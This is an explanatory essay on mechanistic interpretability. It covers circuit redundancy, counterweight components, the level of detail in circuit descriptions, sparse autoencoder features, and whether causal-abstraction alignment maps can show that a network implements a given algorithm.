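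An experiment on single neurons fits this explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When he replaced the activity of 12 chosen neurons with their activity from a question that asked only for the main character, the models answered "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough to make one model prefer "Simba".

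Across three models, patching all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of them, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets of these neurons that each reversed it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. A weaker preference is easier to reverse, so more subsets should be able to reverse it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

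Redundancy also helps explain why repeated searches find different circuits. When either of two connections is enough, small differences between samples of prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections specific to one band mostly ranked near or below the cutoff on a separate measure of importance, which is where such differences would matter.

### Backup parts or counterweights

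Some redundancy seems to appear only after damage, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer in a larger model increased another layer's effect. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suggested teaches models to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

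Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that spare parts switch on. Suppose head A adds 10 to the right name's score, and head B responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Ablating A leaves B with nothing to respond to, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. B appears to have repaired part of the damage, but it follows the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

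To test whether a downstream unit is a backup or a counterweight that offsets the upstream signal, the researchers changed that signal gradually instead of removing it. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 downstream units tested responded roughly in proportion, and most of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit were also counterweights. The researchers claim proportionality only within the range of signals that the prompts naturally produce.

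Whether an ablated run and a normal run contain the same mechanism depends on whether the compensating part is a spare or a counterweight. If a spare part takes over, the network produces the behavior in a way it can but normally doesn't use. If the part is a counterweight, the same mechanism operates in both runs but carries a different signal.

### What interchangeable circuits allow a developer to predict

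The extrapolation argument can still hold when the circuits differ. If a circuit found with common words also works on rare words, the developer can reasonably treat it and the circuit found with rare words as versions of one mechanism. But a transfer test shows this only for the kinds of input it includes.

Suppose a network computes two values, A and B, using circuits that share no parts, and outputs the larger value. On every tested input, both values equal the right answer, so each circuit alone is perfectly faithful and can replace the other. On a new input, A is 8, which is correct, but B is 12, so the network outputs 12. A developer who had chosen A as the mechanism would have predicted 8, and no transfer test on the earlier inputs could have shown that the choice mattered.

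Good transfer can also be uninformative. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent on questions about capital cities, and by 24 percent on ten new questions. But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on other questions changed almost nothing, because they supplied nearly the same signal on every question. That signal explains why their effect transferred, but it gives no reason to expect the right capital on a new question. The neurons in the *Lion King* experiment had similar effects when he rephrased the question, but much weaker effects on questions about other subjects.

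A developer could run several equally faithful circuits on a new input and check whether they agree. In the example with A and B, the disagreement between 8 and 12 would be a warning that the developer could notice without knowing the right answer. This check would probably raise many false alarms, because circuits seem to make unrelated errors even on inputs that the full model handles correctly. Agreement would give only limited reassurance, because every circuit could leave out the same part if that part was idle during testing, as Q was in the doubling network.

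## Coarse and fine descriptions, and what each costs in prediction

The copying circuits for rare and common words share little more than a third of their connections, so they look like different mechanisms when described by their connections. The coarser description "some heads find the target word and copy it to the output" fits them all. A developer who claims that M operates on a new input therefore has to choose how detailed a description of M to use. A finer description covers fewer new inputs, because more has to match, but the inputs it covers should be more like the tested ones.

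### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Some philosophers read the new mechanists as saying that more detail always improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this. He points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, so scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out.

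In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan argued that explanations improve with more *relevant* detail. They treat what needs explaining as a contrast, such as why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", and count a detail as relevant if it makes a difference to that contrast. Component N raises both names' scores equally, so it is relevant only if the contrast is with a word such as "the". On this view, leaving out relevant details can make an explanation easier to use but doesn't make it explain more.

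Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, think mechanists have tended to emphasize specific parts and operations. They argue that scientists sometimes do better to leave out the specifics and use tools such as graph theory to work out how any mechanism with a given pattern of connections will behave. Their examples are network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both X and Y are active. Because Y takes time to build up, Z responds to a lasting signal from X but not to a brief one. This prediction holds whichever genes are involved, so it covers systems that nobody has studied. But the wiring alone doesn't determine how long the signal must last, which depends on how fast Y builds up. A similar description of GPT-2 small would keep the order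 in which heads detect a repeated name, suppress it and output the other name, but omit which heads do each step.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that even a complete mechanistic explanation leaves out details, because the phenomenon it explains usually covers many cases. They would keep what the cases have in common and drop what varies between them. For example, an explanation of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects can't include the name "John", since many of the sentences don't contain it.

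James Woodward, whose theory of causation Craver borrowed, is interested in details that stop mattering once others are fixed. The speeds of individual gas molecules affect the pressure in a sealed container, but at a fixed temperature and volume, redistributing the speeds makes almost no difference. Similarly, a description of the signal from GPT-2 small's repeated-name heads that gives the name's position can leave out the name itself.

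All of these philosophers would drop details that make no difference. Craver and Kaplan would include every detail that makes some difference in a complete explanation, while Levy and Bechtel would sometimes leave some of these out to cover more systems. A developer can ask only which explanation predicts better, but still has to know which details matter on the untested inputs. In the doubling network, all four approaches would let the developer drop Q after testing only small numbers, and the prediction for 1,500 would be wrong.

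Dropping a detail also makes a claim stronger, because the claim then applies to more cases. For example, "If the heads suppress repeated names, the model prefers the right name" applies to the sentences with two Marys, where it is sometimes wrong. Adding the condition that only one of the two names repeats excludes those sentences, which removes the errors but also removes the correct predictions, which were more common.

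### Counting correct, wrong and missing predictions

Franklin-Hall objected that mechanists lack a principled way to choose among true causal descriptions. When the aim is prediction, we can at least count how often each description yields a correct prediction.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 untested prompts and three descriptions of one mechanism. The coarse description makes predictions for all of the prompts, and 90 percent are correct. The middle one covers 6,000 prompts, and 98 percent of its predictions are correct. The fine one covers only 50 prompts, and all of its predictions are correct.

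| Description | Correct | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Middle | 5,880 | 120 | 4,000 |
| Fine | 50 | 0 | 9,950 |

To compare them, let a correct prediction be worth 1, a missing one 0, and a wrong one −*c*. The totals are:

- Coarse: 9,000 − 1,000*c*
- Middle: 5,880 − 120*c*
- Fine: 50

If an error subtracts as much from the score as a correct prediction adds (*c* = 1), the coarse description scores 8,000 and the middle one 5,760. At *c* = 10, the coarse description scores −1,000, which is worse than making no predictions, and the middle one scores 4,680. At *c* = 100, both scores are negative and the fine description is best. The coarse description is best when *c* is below about 3.5, the middle one when *c* is between about 3.5 and 48.6, and the fine one when *c* is higher.

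So no level of detail is best for every purpose. A developer estimating how many customer questions a model will answer correctly can accept many wrong predictions about individual answers, but someone deciding whether to let the model approve prescriptions can't.

Missing predictions may also deserve a penalty, for example if a person has to check those prompts by hand. If the penalty is 1 for each missing prediction, the two crossover points rise to about 8.1 and 98.2. Missing predictions now count against the finer descriptions, so the penalty for an error has to be larger before the extra detail is worthwhile.

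The developer can use different levels of detail for different prompts. Suppose the coarse and middle descriptions make the same predictions on the 6,000 prompts they both cover. The coarse description is then right on 5,880 of those, or 98 percent, which leaves 3,120 correct predictions among the other 4,000, or 78 percent. The middle description's extra conditions separate these two groups without changing any prediction. The developer can release the model for the first group and examine the second more closely.

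Extra detail helps here only by separating likely successes from likely failures. Suppose the fine description covers so few prompts because it requires every head's activity to be within 1 percent of its activity on some tested prompt. If differences that small never affect the answer, the requirement excludes thousands of correct predictions and prevents no errors. Under Woodward's approach, we would drop the requirement. The fine description's perfect score is also hard to establish in practice, because very few tested prompts would fall into such a narrow class.

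### When a simplified model stops matching the original

The invented example assumes the accuracy on untested prompts is known. A real developer would have to estimate it from tested prompts, and a description that fits those well may fit new ones badly. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of this. Before interpreting a network, researchers often simplify its internal activity, for example by keeping only the few dimensions along which the activity varies most. Friedman and colleagues replaced the network's activity with the simplified version and checked whether the network still gave the same answers.

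They trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The trained models seemed to do this in two steps. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second searches for the most recent bracket at the current depth. An attention head searches by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier position, called the key.

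When Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, the simplified model gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original model was still nearly perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

Their analysis suggests that the simplified lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. This would cause an error on the string "([{}]", which needs a ")" to complete it. The round bracket is at depth 1 and the curly one is at depth 3, so a model that tracks only whether depth is odd or even will match the more recent curly bracket and output "}". That information would be enough on strings that never go two levels deeper before closing a bracket.

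Friedman and colleagues also tried making the head attend only to its best match instead of spreading its attention over several positions. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on more deeply nested strings, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time. A simplified description can therefore overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. A developer who studied the four-dimensional version would have underestimated the model on new patterns, and one who studied the single-match version would have overestimated it on deep nesting.

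They found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplifying a head changed more of the models' correct answers in other programming languages than in Java. The gap was largest when the model had to retrieve something exactly, such as a variable name from earlier in the code. For one head, simplification left 75 percent of these answers unchanged in Java but as few as 61 percent in another language. More deeply nested Java code showed no gap, possibly because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

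The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. Some of the gap may also come from using 1,000 training strings to choose which dimensions to keep. More varied strings might help, although the developer may not have them. They also wouldn't help with a dimension that matters a lot for new inputs but varies too little to be kept. The single-match version didn't depend on any sample of strings, and it still failed on deep nesting.

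Coarse descriptions may generalize better to new inputs if researchers choose them for their causal role, as Huang, Tao and colleagues later did when they built predictors from a mechanism's key variables. A developer using a coarse description should measure its accuracy on inputs chosen to differ from the ones used to find it, since it may be much less accurate on them than on familiar inputs.

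### The same tasks in blocks and in neurons

Researchers also choose a level of detail when they decide how large each part should be. Li and Subramani compared two sizes of part in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The coarse parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine parts were individual MLP neurons, with between 229,376 and 350,208 per model.

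They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and answering an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each model, task and size of part, they did the following:

1. They scored every part on each of 1,000 examples, using EAP-IG, and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit.
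2. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.
3. They measured reuse, which is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. They disabled the task's circuit by setting its activity to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on new examples. They then did the same with the other five tasks' circuits. The specificity gap is the first drop minus the average of the other five.

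They also ran the whole procedure with another scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

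In a coarse description, a task uses mostly the same parts from one example to the next, but other tasks use mostly those parts too. For circuits found with EAP-IG, disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit.

This is clearest in the smallest model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10 percent is 24 parts, and on addition an average of 23.7 of them were MLP blocks, so the "addition circuit" is nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. A developer who said that this circuit also operates on a new prompt would be right for almost any prompt. Li and Subramani also included all the connections between the chosen parts, as source-level evaluation does, so they could not detect tasks that use the same parts but connect them differently.

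At the level of individual neurons, a typical example's circuit consists almost entirely of neurons that fewer than half of the other examples use. If "M operates here" means that the same neurons matter, it will be false of most new prompts, including ones where the model does well. Still, disabling the few shared neurons made the models lose an average of 49 percent more of their normal accuracy than disabling the same number of other neurons at random.

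The reuse figures depend on how many examples have to share a part before it counts as reused. If a part has to appear in at least 85 percent of the examples' circuits, average reuse of heads and MLP blocks falls to 60.8 percent with EAP-IG, and reuse of neurons falls to nearly zero.

In one comparison, the choice of scoring method affected the coarse circuits more than the choice of task did. With EAP-IG, the coarse circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.16. But the contrast between coarse and neuron-level circuits appeared with both methods, so it is better supported than any particular list of parts.

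Some coarse parts were specific to a task. When Li and Subramani disabled only the heads and MLP blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition and 25 percent on other tasks. They found no similar effect for the other five tasks.

Reuse resembles coverage rather than accuracy in the invented example, because it indicates how far a description found on some examples fits others. Li and Subramani didn't test whether a model is more likely to be right on a new prompt that uses more of the task's circuit, and they leave open whether high reuse predicts success on related tasks. So their results show how much coverage a developer loses by describing a mechanism neuron by neuron, but not how much accuracy, if any, the developer gains.

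### Whether learned features come at a natural level of detail

If heads are too coarse and neurons too fine, the features found by sparse autoencoders might be a natural unit in between. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these features meet three conditions:

- The set is unique.
- It is complete, so it leaves nothing out.
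- Its members are atomic, which means that they don't break down into simpler features.

A researcher has to decide in advance how many features an autoencoder can use. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the network's activity from its features, so they could add a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant the smaller one had been missing that information, while a worse reconstruction meant it already had the information, which was now counted twice.

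They found both kinds of feature, which shows that small sets of features are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest autoencoder's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29.

Large sets have a different problem, which is that their features may combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues took an autoencoder with 49,152 features and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild those features from 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of the simpler features and asked it to pick the original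 from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The simpler features accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the originals, so they are far from a full replacement, but many of the large autoencoder's features can evidently be broken down.

Leask and colleagues explain why this happens with an example. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any colored shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with room for nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at once, so the larger one learns the combinations even though they add no information.

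The number of features can then decide whether the description covers a new input. Suppose a developer tested every combination except green triangles. With six features, a green triangle activates "green" and "triangle", which were both active during testing, so the developer may conclude that the mechanism is the same. With nine features, it activates a feature that was never active during testing, so the description doesn't cover it. If the network treats green triangles like other colored shapes, the developer can predict its response correctly with six features but not with nine. But if the network has a special response to green triangles, a developer using six features would miss it. Neither set of features shows how the network treats green triangles.

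Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they aren't sure whether canonical units exist.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features as the parts. Average reuse was 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons in the same model and at least 91 percent on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 percent to 41 percent. Features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were. Their one clear advantage was that the task circuits contained an average of 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, so a developer would have much less to check on each new input. Larger autoencoders made little difference to these results on the three tasks where they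 were tried.

The features also failed to account for much of what the model was doing, including 53 percent of the variation in activity at one layer. Li and Subramani left this unexplained activity in place during the ablations, so any part of the mechanism it contained kept working.

Li and Subramani's results for indirect objects help explain why fine parts vary so much between examples. At least half of the examples shared 256 features, but disabling these left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. When they instead disabled each example's own highest-scoring features, the probability of the right name fell to less than 1/160,000 of its previous value. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from example to example. A description that covers both sentences about Mary and sentences about Anna therefore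 has to be based on what the name-selecting features do, because the features themselves differ.

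## Same algorithm or same implementation

Describing the name-selecting features by what they do gives the steps of a computation but leaves open which parts carry them out. Two computations are the same at the algorithm level if they go through the same steps on the same intermediate quantities. They are the same at the implementation level if the same parts, weights or activity patterns carry them out.

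### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

The neuroscientist David Marr drew the best-known version of this distinction in his 1982 book *Vision*. He proposed that a full account of a system that processes information has three levels:

- **Computational level:** what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
- **Algorithmic level:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other.
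- **Implementation level:** what physical parts carry out the steps.

Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might represent them as decimal digits and add from right to left, carrying where necessary. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, though the physical implementation is very different.

*Causal Abstraction* compares mechanistic interpretability to research at Marr's algorithmic level. A network's weights and activity give a complete causal account of what it does, but people can't understand billions of numbers. A list of inputs and outputs is easier to read but leaves out how the network computes the outputs.

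In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same algorithm. He looked for evidence of strong equivalence in how long people take to solve different problems, because two systems that follow the same steps should be slow on the same problems.

Testing a model's outputs can show at most weak equivalence, and only on the tested inputs. The third premise of the extrapolation argument requires something closer to strong equivalence between the tested runs and the new one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests why this would help. It treats explaining a system by its algorithm as a kind of causal explanation. Causal explanations answer questions about what would happen if things were different, including what would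 happen if the model received a new input.

### Why "the same algorithm" has no single meaning

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition of "algorithm" precise enough to separate programs that express the same algorithm from programs that merely compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others:

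- **By division:** divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, until nothing remains. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3.
- **By subtraction:** subtract the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. From 21 and 6, this gives 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, 3 and 6, and finally 3 and 3.

Mathematicians usually call both of these Euclid's algorithm. They also use the name for a version that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. For 8 and 5, the ordinary remainders are 3, 2 and 1, while this version gives 2 and 1. For some inputs, the two versions share only their starting and final states.

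Blass and colleagues think that whether such versions count as the same depends on what you want to do with them. Someone extending the method to a new kind of number cares about the underlying idea, while someone running it on a slow machine cares about the number of steps.

Prediction is another purpose that can determine whether two versions count as the same algorithm. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before it produces a word. Suppose a network could do at most ten subtractions or ten divisions. Either version of Euclid's method would handle 21 and 6. Given 50 and 1, the division version would need one division, but the subtraction version would need 49 subtractions, so a network using it would fail. A developer predicting the network's answers should treat the two versions as different algorithms, even if mathematicians call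 them the same one.

Another of their objections applies even to one person with one purpose. If "the same algorithm" is an equivalence relation, it must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass describes how he alphabetizes exam papers by sorting small piles by hand and then merging the piles in pairs. With one paper per pile, this is merge sort. With all the papers in one pile, it is insertion sort, which most programmers regard as a different algorithm. But making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, and enough such changes turn merge sort into insertion sort.

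The same problem could mislead a developer. A model may handle each slightly longer prompt in almost the same way as the one before, yet handle the longest prompt differently from the shortest, so the developer can't establish the third premise by a chain of small comparisons.

Researchers can still define sameness precisely by deciding in advance which details matter. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023), for example, defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes. Blass and colleagues' argument is compatible with such definitions, but it suggests that none will suit every purpose.

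### Telling two algorithms apart by swapping

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. It gives a precise condition for a network to carry out a given algorithm.

Consider two algorithms for adding three numbers:

- **Left-first:** compute *s* = *a* + *b*, then output *s* + *c*.
- **Right-first:** compute *t* = *b* + *c*, then output *a* + *t*.

Their outputs agree on every input, so no output test can separate them, but an interchange intervention can. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source input (4, 5, 7), which adds up to 16. The researcher takes the intermediate sum from the source and puts it into the run on the base:

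| Algorithm | Sum from the source | Number left from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Right-first | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 | 13 |

Suppose the researcher suspects that a component H holds the intermediate sum. They copy H's activity from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, H is behaving like *a* + *b*. If it outputs 13, H is behaving like *b* + *c*. If it still outputs 6, copying H's activity did not change the answer.

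One pair of inputs is not enough to show that H holds *b* + *c*, though. If H held *a* + *c*, the swap would also give 13, because 4 + 7 + 2 = 13. If the source were changed to (4, 6, 7), the swap would give 14 if H held *b* + *c*, but still 13 if it held *a* + *c*. Researchers therefore test many pairs.

The general definition uses a map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Two procedures must give the same result:

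1. **Intervene, then map.** Set H to 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3), let the network finish, and translate its state. The result is *s* = 9 and an output of 12.
2. **Map, then intervene.** Translate the network's normal state first, which gives *s* = 3 and an output of 6. Then set *s* to 9 in the algorithm, which changes its output to 12.

If the procedures agree for every intervention in a chosen set, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network for that set. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network.

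A variable may also be spread across many neurons. To find it, researchers can re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates and assign each variable some of those coordinates. The function that converts the activity into the new coordinates is called an alignment map. It must be reversible so that researchers can change a coordinate and convert the result back into activity. An alignment map can be as simple as a rotation or as complicated as another neural network.

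### How any algorithm can fit almost any network

A complicated alignment map can make the wrong algorithm fit. Suppose a network has three neurons that hold *a*, *b* and *c*, and its output adds all three at once. An absurd algorithm for the same task multiplies *a* by *b*, divides the product by *a* to get *b* back, and then adds the three numbers. It always gives the right sum for positive numbers.

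An alignment map could also have the coordinates *a* × *b*, *a* and *c*. Copying the product from (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) sets the product to 20 and leaves *a* at 1 and *c* at 3. Converting back to activity sets the second neuron to 20 ÷ 1 = 20, so the network outputs 1 + 20 + 3 = 24, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm will pass this test on every pair of positive inputs, even though the multiplication happens in the map and not in the network.

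Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
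- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second condition makes it possible to build a map that identifies which input the network received, and therefore what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. The third ensures that, after a swap, some activity always leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can be built to select it. The spare neurons keep the information that later layers need. Sutter and colleagues compare the result to extreme overfitting, because building such a map requires perfect information about the network and its inputs.

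A network can fail the second condition by discarding information. If its only hidden neurons hold *a* + *b* and *c*, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activity, so no map can recover *b* + *c* from it. This network therefore fits the left-first algorithm but not the right-first one. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the condition, if we ignore rounding. They also cite evidence that it roughly holds in practice. They are less sure of the third condition, which some language models may violate.

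The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988 when he argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite computation if people can label its states as they like. Sutter and colleagues' result covers interventions as well as ordinary runs, so the problem remains even if an algorithm is required to predict the effects of swaps.

### Fitting algorithms to networks that can't do the task

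The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether one can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next was linear, and the most complex was a reversible neural network.

On one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. Algorithms that first check whether a pair matches fitted the early layers much better than the third layer with linear maps, but fitted every layer almost perfectly with the complicated map. A researcher's choice of map would therefore determine whether they concluded that the network represents a pair's match in the early layers or in all of them. The complicated map even reached more than 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights.

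One algorithm did not fit the network with any map. It copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed around 50 percent, which is what guessing would give if yes and no were equally common. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, since the network did seem to retain the first item. So although the theorem covers any algorithm, a map of limited size still rules some out in practice.

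They also tested language models from the Pythia family on predicting indirect objects. The algorithm checks whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", then outputs the name that appears only once. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with the complicated map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before any training, when none of them could do the task. After training, it fitted the smaller models somewhat worse.

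These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. An untrained model has no algorithm for finding indirect objects, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it uses one, and most of the solution must come from the map.

Another experiment is more encouraging, because testing on new names exposed a mistake. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, where its accuracy was low. A developer who had tested it only on familiar names would have wrongly thought that the algorithm explained the model.

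### What could justify restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can't do the multiplication in the earlier example, because no weighted sum of *a*, *b* and *c* always equals *a* × *b*. But researchers then need a reason to think the restriction matches how networks store information.

The most common reason for using only linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as directions in a layer's activity. If it is true, linear maps can find the network's real variables, but otherwise they will miss some. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some information is not linear, including a study which found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Researchers can't easily test the hypothesis with a method that assumes it.

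In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map was almost perfect throughout. Intuitively, this favors the linear map, because its accuracy depends on what the model can do. They share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have been learning part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

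Linear maps can also be too permissive. The earlier network, which holds *a*, *b* and *c* in separate neurons and adds them all at once, can be linearly mapped to the coordinates *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and *c*. Copying *a* + *b* = 9 from the source while keeping *a* − *b* = −1 from the base sets the first two neurons to 4 and 5. The network then outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the left-first algorithm predicts. If the coordinates are instead *b* + *c*, *b* − *c* and *a*, the same procedure gives 13, as the right-first algorithm predicts. Each algorithm passes the test with its own map, even though the network computes neither intermediate sum.

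*Parasite Features* (2026) shows a related problem, which is that linear maps can link causally unconnected features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A more flexible kind of map made such false pathways more likely. In one of them, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a false pathway doesn't show that the real variable is missing, because the network might encode it in a way that a linear map can't detect.

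A developer interested in prediction can judge a map by whether it works on inputs unlike those used to choose it. This test would reject a map that had memorized the training names. It would not reject the multiplication map if the developer tried only positive numbers, because that map works for all of them. To rule it out, the developer has to work out where the algorithm would fail. If *a* is 0, the algorithm has to divide by 0 and can't recover *b*, but the network still gives the right sum. Two algorithms that give the same answers on the inputs already tried may fail on different inputs, and testing those inputs can show which algorithm better describes the network.

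### Defining sameness by implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva look for a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first having to work out what either one's algorithm is. They call an algorithm described with a chosen set of variables an "interpretation". Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

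The left-first and right-first algorithms are not equivalent by this standard, provided the choice of map is restricted, because the network that keeps only *a* + *b* and *c* implements the first but not the second. Sun and Toneva also define a distance between interpretations, so sameness can be a matter of degree. Blass and colleagues' example of the exam piles fits a graded notion better than an all-or-nothing one, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

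It might seem better to define sameness without choosing any variables. Sun and Toneva prove that this goes wrong. If two networks give the same outputs on a task, then "they are the same at some level of description" is always true, and they show this in three ways:

- Describe each network as a single step from input to output. The two descriptions are identical.
- Build a third network that runs both networks side by side and averages their outputs. Each of the original networks is then a correct simplified description of the third. Combining the left-first and right-first adders this way gives an average of 6 and 6 on the input (1, 2, 3).
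- If each network has a part that does nothing, translate each into the other by using the idle part for storage. One number can encode a whole list of numbers. Alternating the digits of 12 and 57, for example, gives 1527, from which anyone can recover both. The idle part in one network can therefore stand for all the working parts of the other.

Without a chosen level of description, then, Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is no different from weak equivalence. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers have to choose the variables, restrict the maps, and accept that one network will have several correct interpretations. This supports Blass and colleagues' view that whether two algorithms are the same depends on a choice. As with the choice of phenomenon, though, the answer is a matter of fact once someone has made the choice.

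### Six ways to recognize a permutation

To test their method where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva had networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for repeated numbers. For each procedure, they trained 100 transformers of different sizes to follow its steps. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so it was hard to tell from their outputs which procedure each one used.

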